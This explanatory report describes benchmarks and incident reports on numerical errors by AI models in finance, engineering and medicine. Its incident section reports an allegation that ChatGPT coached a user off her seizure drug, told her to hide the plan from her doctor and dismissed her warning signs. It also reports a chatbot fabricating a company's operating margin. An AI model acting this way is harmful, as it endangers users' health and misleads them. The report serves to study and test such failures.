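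The fabrications were repetitive. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the most heavily trained version, whatever the source text was about. One text reported 142% growth in data-centre revenue and gave no dollar amounts, but that version's summary gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 11%. A tester can easily detect repeated fabrications by having the model summarise unrelated documents and counting the figures that recur.

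Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result, since a version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 problems, while the original model never did. The larger number of training examples doesn't explain it either. A version trained on 3,500 writing examples fabricated overt amounts less often (64.6%) than the mixed version with the same number of examples. That comparison is limited, because the writing-only version often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. The study also covers only one small model and one largely synthetic training set, so it doesn't show that every financial model behaves this way, but it is a good reason to test a model before and after fine-tuning.

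### Judging an answer against a filing

Some products use a second model to judge whether an answer agrees with the source document. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on filings with the American securities regulator, and *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how the test works. Each item starts with a passage of about 500 tokens and a question about it. Llama 3.3 70B wrote correct and wrong answers, and human experts checked a subset. The test then adds real text from filings to bring the total to as many as 30,000 tokens, with the passage at the beginning, middle or end.

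Ji and colleagues report that untrained models had severe difficulty with long documents and that fine-tuning on PHANTOM helped. In *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a post on an accounting-software blog, Thrift (2026) reports that small models with about 7 billion parameters did only slightly better than random guessing.

In PHANTOM, an answer's length is a clue to whether it is correct. Chen and colleagues found that wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0. The shortest wrong answer had 28 words, while half of the correct answers had 25 or fewer. A program that labeled answers under 28 words correct and all others wrong would therefore be right at least 75% of the time without using the filings. A high PHANTOM score shows little unless it is well above 75%. Nearly 30% of the wrong answers also contain no digits, so the score doesn't specifically measure how well a model detects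 numerical errors.

Chen and colleagues generated new wrong answers of nine types to find out which errors a judging model misses. Their first detector missed 6.8% of the numerical errors and 11.1% of those involving dates or periods, but 38.2% of the reasoning errors. It would presumably detect an altered revenue figure in the income statement above more often than a margin that left out restructuring.

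About 89% of the test items were wrong answers, so flagging everything would have scored higher than the detector's overall accuracy of 80.2%. A revised detector reached 95.6%, but it also had the correct answer for comparison, which an analyst with a new question wouldn't have. That help can matter a lot. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) reports that models detected altered financial texts much better when they could see the original.

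### Checking a statement for errors

An auditor often has no original to compare with and must decide whether the figures fit together. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, May 2026) tested whether AI models can do this, using balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements from 43 large American companies. In the altered sets of statements, software changed one figure by 0.5% to 20%, and the model had to say whether each set contained an error. The main comparison used 43 clean sets and 62 altered ones.

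Nine of the fourteen complete runs flagged 95 to 100% of the clean statements. Seven of them, including runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every statement. This gave them perfect recall, the share of altered statements caught, but their flags did not distinguish altered statements from clean ones. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, caught all 62 alterations and raised no false alarms, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every clean statement. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to repeat the test.

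Most of the false alarms rested on correct arithmetic. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for the 41 clean statements it had flagged and found that 39 described a real difference between the displayed figures. In Cisco's statement, for example, the model correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of assets such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement didn't list. A calculator would have confirmed the difference without correcting the mistake, which was to treat the displayed items as if they should add up to the total.

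A conventional program has the same problem. With 15 rules that always held in the clean data, it raised no false alarms but caught only 53% of the errors in the full collection. When Panda added rules that ignored missing items, bringing the total to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

The instructions may have caused some of the false alarms. All fourteen runs used the same checklist, which included simplified subtotals and could have encouraged models to treat the displayed items as complete. Panda wrote a version that warns about missing items but didn't compare the models on it. The results are strong evidence that this checklist is unsafe with many models, but weaker evidence that the models can't check accounts.

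Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also needs correcting. Changing $532 million by 0.5% produced $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and Claude cited the decimals in some of its explanations. After Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, recall fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. The 79% is a better guide to performance on real accounts, where an incorrect figure normally has the same format as those around it.

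The system flagged none of the 43 clean statements, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%. Suppose ten statements in a thousand contain an error. At 79% recall and an 8.2% false-alarm rate, the system would flag about eight of the ten, along with 81 clean ones, and an accountant would have to read eleven flagged statements on average to find one error.

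### Calculating tax returns

Tax returns test both finding and combining, because the model has to choose the right rules and carry each result to later lines. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that the best model calculated fewer than a third of simplified American federal returns correctly. Models used the wrong tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility for benefits. As in the compound-interest example, the score depended on the tolerance. Accepting results within $5 raised the share of correct returns by 15 to 20 percentage points. Many of these near misses may come from the tables, which set one amount of tax for each $50 band of income. A model that applies the tax rate to the exact income can be a few dollars off.

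*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year. In some runs the models calculated each return directly. In others they translated the official forms and instructions into a program that calculated the returns. The figures below are the shares of returns that were entirely correct.

| Model | Direct | Direct, with web search | Program, one attempt | Program, after self-debugging | Program, after line-by-line repair |
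|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

In both kinds of repair, the model ran its program on sample returns with known answers and then corrected the program. The final test used different returns, written by accountants. Line-by-line repair is the paper's own method, but ordinary self-debugging worked better for both Claude models. The paper gives 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the two groups may not have covered the same cases. That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 66% and 100%.

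With web search, GPT-6 got 88.6% of individual lines right but only 66% of whole tax returns. Accuracy on whole returns matters more to taxpayers, because they file the whole return. Developers can use line-by-line scoring to see which line went wrong first.

### Building spreadsheets and working as an agent

Financial analysts often produce spreadsheets with hundreds of linked figures. For *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026), Poeltl, Yen and colleagues asked more than 20 AI agents to build financial models from inputs and instructions. The 101 tasks included company valuations and debt schedules, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

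That figure understates the agents' numerical ability. To pass, an agent had to answer all of a task's numerical questions correctly and satisfy nearly all applicable criteria for layout, clarity and ease of revision. One task has 130 questions. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would get them all right only 27% of the time. Even so, numerical accuracy was below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

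Most of the numerical errors came from misreading instructions or poor professional judgement. One agent paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. Another compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget that excluded it. Poeltl and colleagues also describe easy mistakes to make in the 130-question task. For example, a cost of $100 a day should come to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but dividing the annual total by twelve gives $3,041.67 for each. The annual total is still correct, so a reviewer who checks only that will miss the error.

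*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gives examples of errors agents made when working in existing workbooks. One agent, calculating a debt-to-equity ratio, copied the numerator from a neighbouring ratio without checking that it used the same definition of debt. Another was supposed to change a cell's font colour but instead changed its value from −0.3 to 0.3. Testers should therefore compare the whole workbook before and after the task, including cells the agent had no reason to change.

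A research agent has to find its own inputs, and it may take them from the wrong company, year or version of a filing. Spreadsheet tests that supply the inputs can't measure those errors. To measure them, the tester can have the agent record the document, page, period and unit of each figure as it reads, then rerun the task with the correct inputs. If the second result is right, the fault was in the research. If it is still wrong, the tester has to check the formulas.

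## Measuring errors in engineering quantities

Researchers can usually check a revenue figure against the company's accounts, but the right answer to an engineering question depends partly on which formula suits the structure and which standard applies. To check a design, an engineer must at least choose a method, find material values in a standard, calculate, and judge whether the result is safe.

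In an invented case, which is not design advice, a 4 m steel beam rests on supports at its ends and carries 5 kN per metre. The rules require a safety factor of 1.5 on the load, which makes it 7.5 kN per metre. The largest bending moment is

7.5 × 4² ÷ 8 = 15 kN·m

The beam's section modulus, a measure of how well its cross-section resists bending, is 60,000 mm³, so the maximum stress is 250 N/mm². The standard allows up to 235 N/mm² for this grade of steel, so the beam is too weak.

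| Task | Mistake | Stress (N/mm²) | Limit (N/mm²) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | 250 | 235 | Too weak |
| Choosing the method | Uses the formula for rigidly fixed ends, which divides by 12 instead of 8 | 167 | 235 | Strong enough |
| Finding the value | Reads the limit for the next grade of steel | 250 | 275 | Strong enough |
| Calculating | Divides incorrectly | 225 | 235 | Strong enough |
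| Judging | Accepts a stress 6% over the limit | 250 | 235 | Strong enough |

Each of the four mistakes leads the model to approve a beam that should fail, so a tester who marks only the verdict can't tell which one occurred. As in the dosing tests, the tester can separate the mistakes by changing what the question supplies. Leaving out the formula tests whether the model chooses the right method, and leaving out the limit tests whether it can find the limit. To test judgement alone, the tester can supply finished results just above and just below the limit. The model's false approval rate is the share of unsafe designs that it approves.

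### Problems with known steps

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) is a benchmark that grades the steps of a solution as well as the final answer. Its 150 templates are short programs that choose realistic values, write a problem and solve it, so every intermediate value is known exactly.

One template asks for the peak flow of rainwater from an area of land:

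Q = C × i × A ÷ 360

Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, C is the runoff coefficient (roughly the share of the rain that runs off), i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and A is the area in hectares. Some versions of the problem have two kinds of land, so the solver must first average C, weighted by area. Suppose 6 hectares have a C of 0.9, 4 hectares have a C of 0.3, and 60 mm of rain falls per hour. The weighted average C is 0.66 and the flow is 1.1 m³/s. A model that ignores the areas will use 0.60 and get 1.0 m³/s, and the error can be traced to its average C.

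A scoring program checks the final answer, looks for the expected intermediate values and recalculates the arithmetic that the model shows. A language model acts as judge only for intermediate values that the program can't find. Eleven models answered 15 versions of each problem, or 2,250 versions in all.

| Model | Final-answer score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% |
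| Kimi K3 | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% |

The best models score close to the maximum on this kind of problem, which fits GPT-6 Astra's 49 out of 50 on well-defined physics calculations. However, weaker models have large gaps that the averages don't show. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scored only 51% in geotechnical engineering, which deals with soils and foundations. Across the models, each additional intermediate value in a solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

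Three engineering experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. By majority, they attributed 87 to calculation slips and 39 to conceptual errors, meaning a wrong formula, a wrong setup or something invented. Almost none were unit errors. The experts checked the categories from most to least fundamental and stopped at the first that applied, so an answer with both a wrong formula and a slip counted as conceptual. This makes the finding that most of the errors were slips more convincing.

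An earlier version of the benchmark, called EngChain, had 90 templates and found mostly conceptual errors. Both the templates and the models have changed since, so the reversal doesn't measure how much models have improved. In the newer test, two of the four models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, ran without reasoning and made 57 of the 87 slips. Reasoning raised their overall scores by 12 and 7 points, so slips may be a smaller share of their remaining errors when they use it. Conceptual errors made up about a third of the experts' readings on harder problems, compared with 8% on easy ones.

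### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An engineer may reuse a model's method on the next design, so a wrong rule can do harm even when the first answer is right. Gull and colleagues tested whether checks detect such rules by taking 60 correct solutions and misstating a rule in each without changing any digits.

One solution was for a water channel with a cross-section of 6.48 m² and a wetted perimeter of 7.5 m. Its hydraulic radius is the area divided by the wetted perimeter, 6.48 ÷ 7.5 = 0.864 m. The altered solution gave the rule as perimeter divided by area but kept the correct numbers. Following that rule would give 1.157, and using this value in the standard flow formula would overstate the channel's capacity by more than a fifth.

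The automatic checks caught none of the 60 misstated rules, and the best of four language models acting as judges caught 22. Checking the units would have caught the channel error, because dividing metres by square metres doesn't give metres, but it can't catch a wrong rule whose units are right.

Such errors seem to be rare in ordinary textbook problems. When experts labelled every step of 300 solutions by five other models, they found 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, and 175 were calculation slips. The planted errors therefore show how weak the checks are, but not how often they are needed.

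Specialist problems give models more chances to choose the wrong theory. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) uses 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flow, which engineers must understand to design heat shields for very fast vehicles. The researchers graded each answer by its percentage error and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, grade the derivation on eight points, such as the choice of formula, the units and whether the result was physically plausible.

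| Model | Error under 1% | 1 to 10% | 10 to 50% | 50% or more, or no answer | Derivation score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 29.0% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 87.9 |
| GLM-5 | 47.1% | 29.3% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 77.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 28.3% | 14.8% | 23.3% | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 9.8% | 13.8% | 24.3% | 52.1% | 42.0 |

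In one problem, models had to prove that the dimensionless pressure on a body stops depending on its Mach number (its speed relative to sound) at very high speeds. GPT-5.2 reached this conclusion using a theory for moderate supersonic speeds that breaks down in hypersonic flow, and its derivation scored 20. GLM-5 used a suitable theory and scored 100. Zheng and colleagues point out that a program comparing only the conclusions would have passed both. But the problem stated the conclusion in advance, so the example is weaker evidence that models reach correct numbers by wrong methods.

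A high derivation score doesn't guarantee a sound method, because formula choice carries only 20 of the 100 points. A solution with the wrong formula and full marks for everything else would score 80, slightly more than GLM-5's average. The judge was also more lenient than a human expert on physical plausibility, which is one of the things that matter most for safety. The paper's model count is inconsistent, since it gives a total of 13 but ranks 12 and names six others that it excluded. The error bands are more useful than the derivation score for decisions about real designs, and testers should report formula selection separately.

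Zheng and colleagues conclude that choosing the formula is the main weakness. The judge labelled this error more often than any other, but it made up only about 18% of the error labels. In a separate experiment, they gave two models either a calculator or a sheet of 20 common formulas.

| Answers with an error under 1% | No help | Calculator | Formula sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
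| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 38.1% | 40.5% |

The calculator removed about a tenth of GPT-5.2's less accurate answers, so arithmetic can't be the main problem. The formula sheet removed even fewer. Some problems may have needed formulas that weren't on the sheet, and a model can also fail to identify that a formula on the sheet applies.

These results seem to contradict EngTrace, where calculation slips were the main cause of error. The likely reason is that the two tests require different work from the model. EngTrace covers the core of an engineering degree and states the formula in some questions. When Gull and colleagues supplied the equations for nearly every template, only the weakest of three models clearly improved. In hypersonic flow, GPT-5.2's derivations scored 93 on a widely published theory of surface pressure and 12 on viscous interaction, which few books outside the specialist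 literature cover. A model's score on drains and beams would therefore be of little use to a firm that designs heat shields.

### When the problem is incomplete

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, compare complete problems with open-ended ones at three levels, which they illustrate with drones.

At level 1, the model applies one formula. A drone that uses 200 W for 30 minutes consumes 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules.

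At level 2, the model has to combine several steps. For example, a drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, using 180 W on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Each half takes six minutes, so the flight needs 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours. The battery holds 8 Ah × 11.1 V = 88.8 watt-hours, which is enough.

At level 3, the model has to design a drone system for city deliveries that balances range, payload and cost. The question doesn't give the wind, the battery's age or the required reserve. If the return flight takes as much energy as the outward one, the round trip needs 79.2 watt-hours, which the battery can supply. But with the 20% reserve that Zhou and colleagues suggest in their example, only 71 watt-hours are available and the drone shouldn't take off. The arithmetic is no harder than at level 2, but the solver has to think of the return flight and the reserve.

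Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier. Most got 70 to 90% of level 1 problems right. At level 2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 80%, while several small models fell below 40%. On the 43 open-ended problems, the best models scored close to 7.0, small ones scored below 4.0 and the human average was 8.58. In one case, Llama 4 Maverick, which did well on the structured problems, got no points for weighing competing aims because it didn't discuss any trade-offs.

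How far scores fall between levels is hard to measure, because the first two levels are scored on exact answers and the third on qualities such as handling uncertainty. The human scores also came from award-winning competition entries and top students, so they represent excellent work rather than an average engineer's. The results still give good reason to test incomplete problems separately, but they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

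For levels 1 and 2, Zhou and colleagues wrote three variants of each problem, a method other testers can copy. The first changes the numbers and the setting, the second adds the engineering knowledge the problem needs, and the third turns it into pure mathematics. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.4 points lower when the numbers and setting changed. Adding the knowledge raised its score by 16.6 points, and removing the engineering context raised it by another 15.5. It could do much of the mathematics but often failed to identify what to calculate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score changed by less than three points at each step, so supplying formulas would have helped it little.

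*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of 57,750 questions from nine fields, in categories such as calculation, design and troubleshooting. Three language models scored answers to about a tenth of the questions on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5 averaged 4.48, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 4.30, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.96. Design questions were the hardest for every model. GPT-5 scored 2 or less on 0.1% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 17.8%.

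These marks are weak evidence of whether a number is safe to use, because a language model, GPT-5 Mini, also wrote the reference answers. The models that wrote, answered and marked the questions include an OpenAI model in each group, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini belong to the same family, although Naser and colleagues argue that the three groups share no training pipeline. They also estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers contain invented material, based on how often leading models disagreed with them. If those models had all learned the same outdated value, they would agree with the faulty reference and the estimate would miss it. The benchmark can help a developer notice that a new version of a model has become worse at, say, troubleshooting, but a firm that needs correct numbers should have engineers write or check the answers.

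### Clauses of design codes

Design codes and standards set many of the limits that engineers use, and a model can get these limits wrong in several ways. Suppose clause 7.3 of an invented standard requires at least 1.5 bolt diameters between the centre of a bolt and the edge of a plate, or 2 diameters if the fabricator punches the hole instead of drilling it. For a 20 mm bolt in a punched hole, the minimum is 40 mm.

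| Model's answer | Fault | Would looking up the clause in the current edition reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 mm, under clause 7.9 | The clause doesn't exist | Yes |
| 35 mm, under clause 7.3 | The previous edition required 1.75 diameters | Yes, if the reviewer compares the values |
| 30 mm, under clause 7.3 | The model missed the exception for punched holes | Only if the reviewer reads the whole clause |

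A program that only checks that clause 7.3 exists and contains the figure 1.5 would mark the last answer correct. A test should therefore score the edition, clause, condition and value separately. It can use pairs of questions that differ only in whether the hole is punched or drilled, then omit that detail to see whether the model asks for it. The tester should also ask what clause 7.9, which does not exist, requires, because a model that describes it will probably invent other clauses.

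ERI isn't a reliable guide to this ability, although it has a category called "code". Naser and colleagues first define the category as guidance on codes and standards, but they set its difficulty levels in terms of scripts and functions and attribute small models' low scores to limited exposure to engineering code in training. The leading models' averages above 4.1 may therefore partly measure programming. Naser and colleagues also warn that some answers may rely on superseded standards, and that the benchmark can't certify compliance with any code. AECBench is a better starting point for a construction firm because, as they describe it, it includes questions based on building codes and tables.

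*StructureClaw* (2026) tests agents that build and analyse structural models. It records each action and compares the finished model and its numerical results with stored references. The record can show that an agent never ran the analysis it describes, but it can't prove that the engineering is right, and the paper doesn't claim full compliance with design codes or suitability for construction. A valid model can also fail the test because it differs from the reference. In the beam example, dividing by 12 would be correct if the connections held the ends rigid, so a tester has to state how the connections behave or accept more than one answer.

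### Drawings and tolerances

Engineers get much of their information from drawings, but a text-only test such as EngTrace can't measure how often a model misreads them. Naser and colleagues mention two benchmarks that include images, AECV-Bench, which uses floor plans, and SoM-1K, which uses diagrams of strength-of-materials problems. In SoM-1K, models could do better with an expert's written description than with the diagram. A manufacturer can make the same comparison with its own parts by giving the model a drawing in one run and a list of the dimensions in another. If only the answer from the drawing is wrong, the model probably misread the drawing.

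Stacked parts need a more specific test because the drawing may not show which tolerance rule applies. Suppose four spacers, each 10 mm thick with a tolerance of ±0.10 mm, have to slide together into a slot. Their nominal combined thickness is 40 mm, but two common rules give different limits for how far it may vary.

- Worst case: 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = ±0.40 mm
- Root-sum-square: √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = ±0.20 mm

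The worst-case rule allows for all four spacers being at their limits in the same direction. Root-sum-square assumes that they vary independently around 10 mm, so thinner spacers usually offset thick ones. A model using the worst-case rule would make the slot 40.40 mm wide, while one using root-sum-square would make it 40.20 mm. Both widths look reasonable, and the arithmetic is correct for each.

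If the spacers vary independently and normally, and ±0.10 mm covers three standard deviations, only about one stack in 740 will be too thick for the 40.20 mm slot. But if a worn tool makes every spacer slightly thick, ranging from 10.02 to 10.10 mm, each one still passes inspection, yet the average stack is 40.24 mm thick. If that range also covers three standard deviations either side of the mean, about 93% of the stacks will jam.

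The wider slot prevents jams but can let the assembly rattle. Suppose this happens when the gap exceeds 0.45 mm. If the spacers are independent, about 23% of assemblies with a 40.40 mm slot will rattle, compared with almost none with a 40.20 mm slot.

If the customer can't accept a single jam or rattle, neither width works. The stack can be anywhere from 39.60 to 40.40 mm thick, a range of 0.80 mm, but the gap can vary by only 0.45 mm. Even with a perfect slot, each spacer would need a tolerance of about ±0.056 mm. A model that always returns a slot width will miss the answer that no width works, which would save the manufacturer from cutting a useless part.

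Tolerance stacking isn't among EngTrace's 42 subject areas, so a manufacturer can't infer this ability from a high score there. Its own test should contain at least four kinds of question:

- Some should say that every assembly must fit, which calls for the worst-case rule.
- Others should allow a small failure rate and supply measurements showing that the parts vary independently, which supports root-sum-square.
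- A third group should leave out both facts. The model should then ask for them, or give both results and explain the difference.
- The last group should use uneven tolerances. A spacer marked 10 mm, +0/−0.20 mm, has the same total range as one marked ±0.10 mm, but its middle value is 9.90 mm, so four of them centre on 39.60 mm.

The tester can produce the answers with a short simulation that draws thousands of sets of parts, adds up their thicknesses and counts how many assemblies jam and how many rattle. Those two rates are also the best measure of the model's error, because percentage error can be misleading. If the right slot is 40.40 mm and the model answers 40.20 mm, its error is 0.5%, which would fall in the most accurate band of the hypersonic test. If the question asks for the variation of the stack instead, the same mistake gives ±0.20 mm when the answer is ±0.40 mm, an error of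 50%.

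## What incident reports show and leave out

Incident reports can prove that a particular error happened in real use, and the fuller ones show how it got past the people involved. Unlike a tester, who knows the right answer before asking the question, someone who reports an incident usually starts with a harmed patient or an odd figure and has to work back to the number behind it, often after much of the evidence has gone.

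### A heart drug in OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, the clinical tool that did best in the dialysis cases, also recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. Jessica Bergsbaken and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported this in 2026 in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. To judge the danger, a reader would need to look in the paper for the drug, the recommended dose and the correct dose, since a dose 50% too high matters much more for digoxin than for a drug with a wide safety margin.

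WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog, explains that the team found the errors by asking the tool selected questions about drug therapy, so the case is closer to a test result than to an accident. The team also found faults in how OpenEvidence summarised its sources. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy reports that one answer to a question about managing a miscarriage summarised research that didn't apply. A busy doctor could easily miss this kind of fault, because the cited study is real and the doctor would have to open it to see that it concerns something else. Bergsbaken advises using such tools alongside other references.

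### The lamotrigine lawsuit

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her death that February. Wan had epilepsy, and her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for cutting her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 mg to zero in about 25 days. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they argue the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

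Lamotrigine had reduced Wan's seizures but sometimes made it hard for her to find words, according to Cara's *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (2026). Amazon laid her off in November 2025, and she feared that this side effect would hurt her in job interviews when her stay in the United States depended on them. ChatGPT at times advised her to talk to her doctor. But her parents allege that it also urged her to continue with a plan to come off the drug when she had doubts, and told her not to mention the plan at an appointment on 29 January. When she reported trouble speaking and possible seizures, it allegedly replied that these were only withdrawal symptoms.

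In an earlier exchange about the woman cutting up pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT approved the idea as a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* that they had never heard the term.

The main statements about the case have very different support.

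| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy | The county medical examiner's finding, as her parents cite it |
| Her blood held 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14 | A test after her death, as her parents cite it |
| ChatGPT helped her reduce the drug towards zero | Her chats, to which *New York Times* reporters had full access |
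| Stopping the drug contributed to her death | Her parents' allegation |
| OpenAI put engagement and growth ahead of safeguards | Her parents' allegation |

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) appeared the day after the filing, before any court had ruled on either allegation. Wan's blood level of the drug was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range, which fits someone who had stopped or nearly stopped taking it. The level can't show whether she would have lived if she had kept taking the drug. Harrison Dupré writes that Wan died of a seizure, which is more specific than the official cause.

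Identifying the wrong number is harder than it looks. According to the lamotrigine label published by the FDA, the American drug regulator, patients should stop the drug over at least two weeks, cutting the dose by about half each week. From 400 mg, that gives 200 mg after one week, 100 mg after two and 50 mg after three. A 25-day schedule is longer than the label's minimum, so it would pass a check of its length alone, but that check wouldn't show whether each step was small enough.

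The label's schedule is for patients who, with their doctor, have good reason to stop, and it doesn't make stopping safe for someone whose seizures the drug controls. According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* report, doctors called the reduction unsafe and warned that it could trigger seizures. The alleged error is best described as a wrong target dose. The schedule ended at 0 mg on about 10 February, but the right dose was the prescribed 400 mg until a doctor changed it.

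OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Wan had mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before a family friend found her body. Pusateri's statement is accurate about the product, but it doesn't show whether a newer model would have answered differently. That question is also harder to study now because nobody can repeat the conversation in the version she used.

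Developers can still learn about testing from the case. DoseBench, the test about painkillers, asks each question on its own, whereas Wan exchanged more than 270,000 messages with ChatGPT over about three years. A test closer to her situation would use a long conversation in which the user badly wants one answer, gives reasons for it, and then begins to report warning signs. A model could do well on separate questions and still give the answer the user wants under that pressure.

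### When the quantity was not the problem

Some well-known cases of harmful AI advice involve no numerical error. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide to remove chloride from his diet. After three months, he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that builds up with long exposure to bromide. The error was in the substance rather than the dose, because no amount of sodium bromide is a suitable replacement for table salt.

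ChatGPT's part is also uncertain. His doctors, who described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), never saw his conversation and couldn't verify it, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes. The doctors asked ChatGPT a similar question and got an answer that mentioned bromide. This makes the man's account more plausible, but he may have seen a warning, asked about something other than food, or misread the reply. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment and users should not rely on the output as their only source.

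A lawsuit from May 2026 is a similar borderline case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, blames ChatGPT for his overdose. They allege that it recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested that he could add the antihistamine Benadryl. If that is right, the main fault was the combination, and someone who checked each dose only against that drug's own limit could find nothing wrong.

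### Wrong figures in published finance

In January 2023, the technology site CNET published an AI-written guide to compound interest. The guide listed the first-year earnings on $10,000 in a savings account at 3% a year as $10,300, which is the balance; the earnings would be $300. Reporters at the news site Futurism noticed the mistake by reading the article. CNET corrected it, checked all 77 articles it had produced with the AI tool, issued corrections to 41 of them and paused the project.

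CNET corrected 41 of the articles, or 53%, but not every correction involved a wrong number. Its editor said only a few articles needed substantial changes, while others had smaller faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. Still, the check is far more informative than the original complaint because CNET knew how many articles there were and reviewed every one.

A month later, Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot by having it summarise the quarterly results of the clothing company Gap. The researcher Dmitri Brereton compared the summary with Gap's announcement.

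| Measure | Bing's adjusted figure | Gap's adjusted figure | Gap's unadjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% | 37.4% |
| Operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% | 4.6% |

The adjusted figures leave out certain one-off items. The gross margin Bing gave, 37.4%, was a copying error, because it is the unadjusted figure from the announcement. The operating margin was fabricated. It appears nowhere in the document and made Gap look about 50% more profitable than it was. Microsoft replied that it expected the system to make mistakes during the preview. Both cases involve models that are now very old, but testers still check financial answers for the two faults found in the Gap summary.

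Customers have also relied on wrong figures. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that a traveller could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

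That decision settles who had to pay, but not why the chatbot gave the wrong period. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system it was, so it may have been a language model or a set of badly written scripted answers. A database entry that lists the case as an AI error records the harm correctly, but its account of the cause is a guess.

### Tracing an engineering error

An engineering mistake may not show until a structure is under load, and by then the people who did the calculation may have moved on. But engineers can trace a wrong number thoroughly when the records survive, as they did long before language models in the case of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. Its concrete base sank in a fjord during a test in 1991, when one of its walls cracked and let in more water than the pumps could remove.

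Investigators found that a computer analysis had underestimated the shear stress in the walls by 47%, so the true stress was nearly 1.9 times the calculated one. The analysis had divided the walls into elements that were too crude to represent them accurately. The steel reinforcement was also badly anchored. A more careful calculation then predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 m, close to the actual depth of 65 m. The investigators therefore knew the original figure, the correct one and the origin of the error, and they had an independent check on their explanation.

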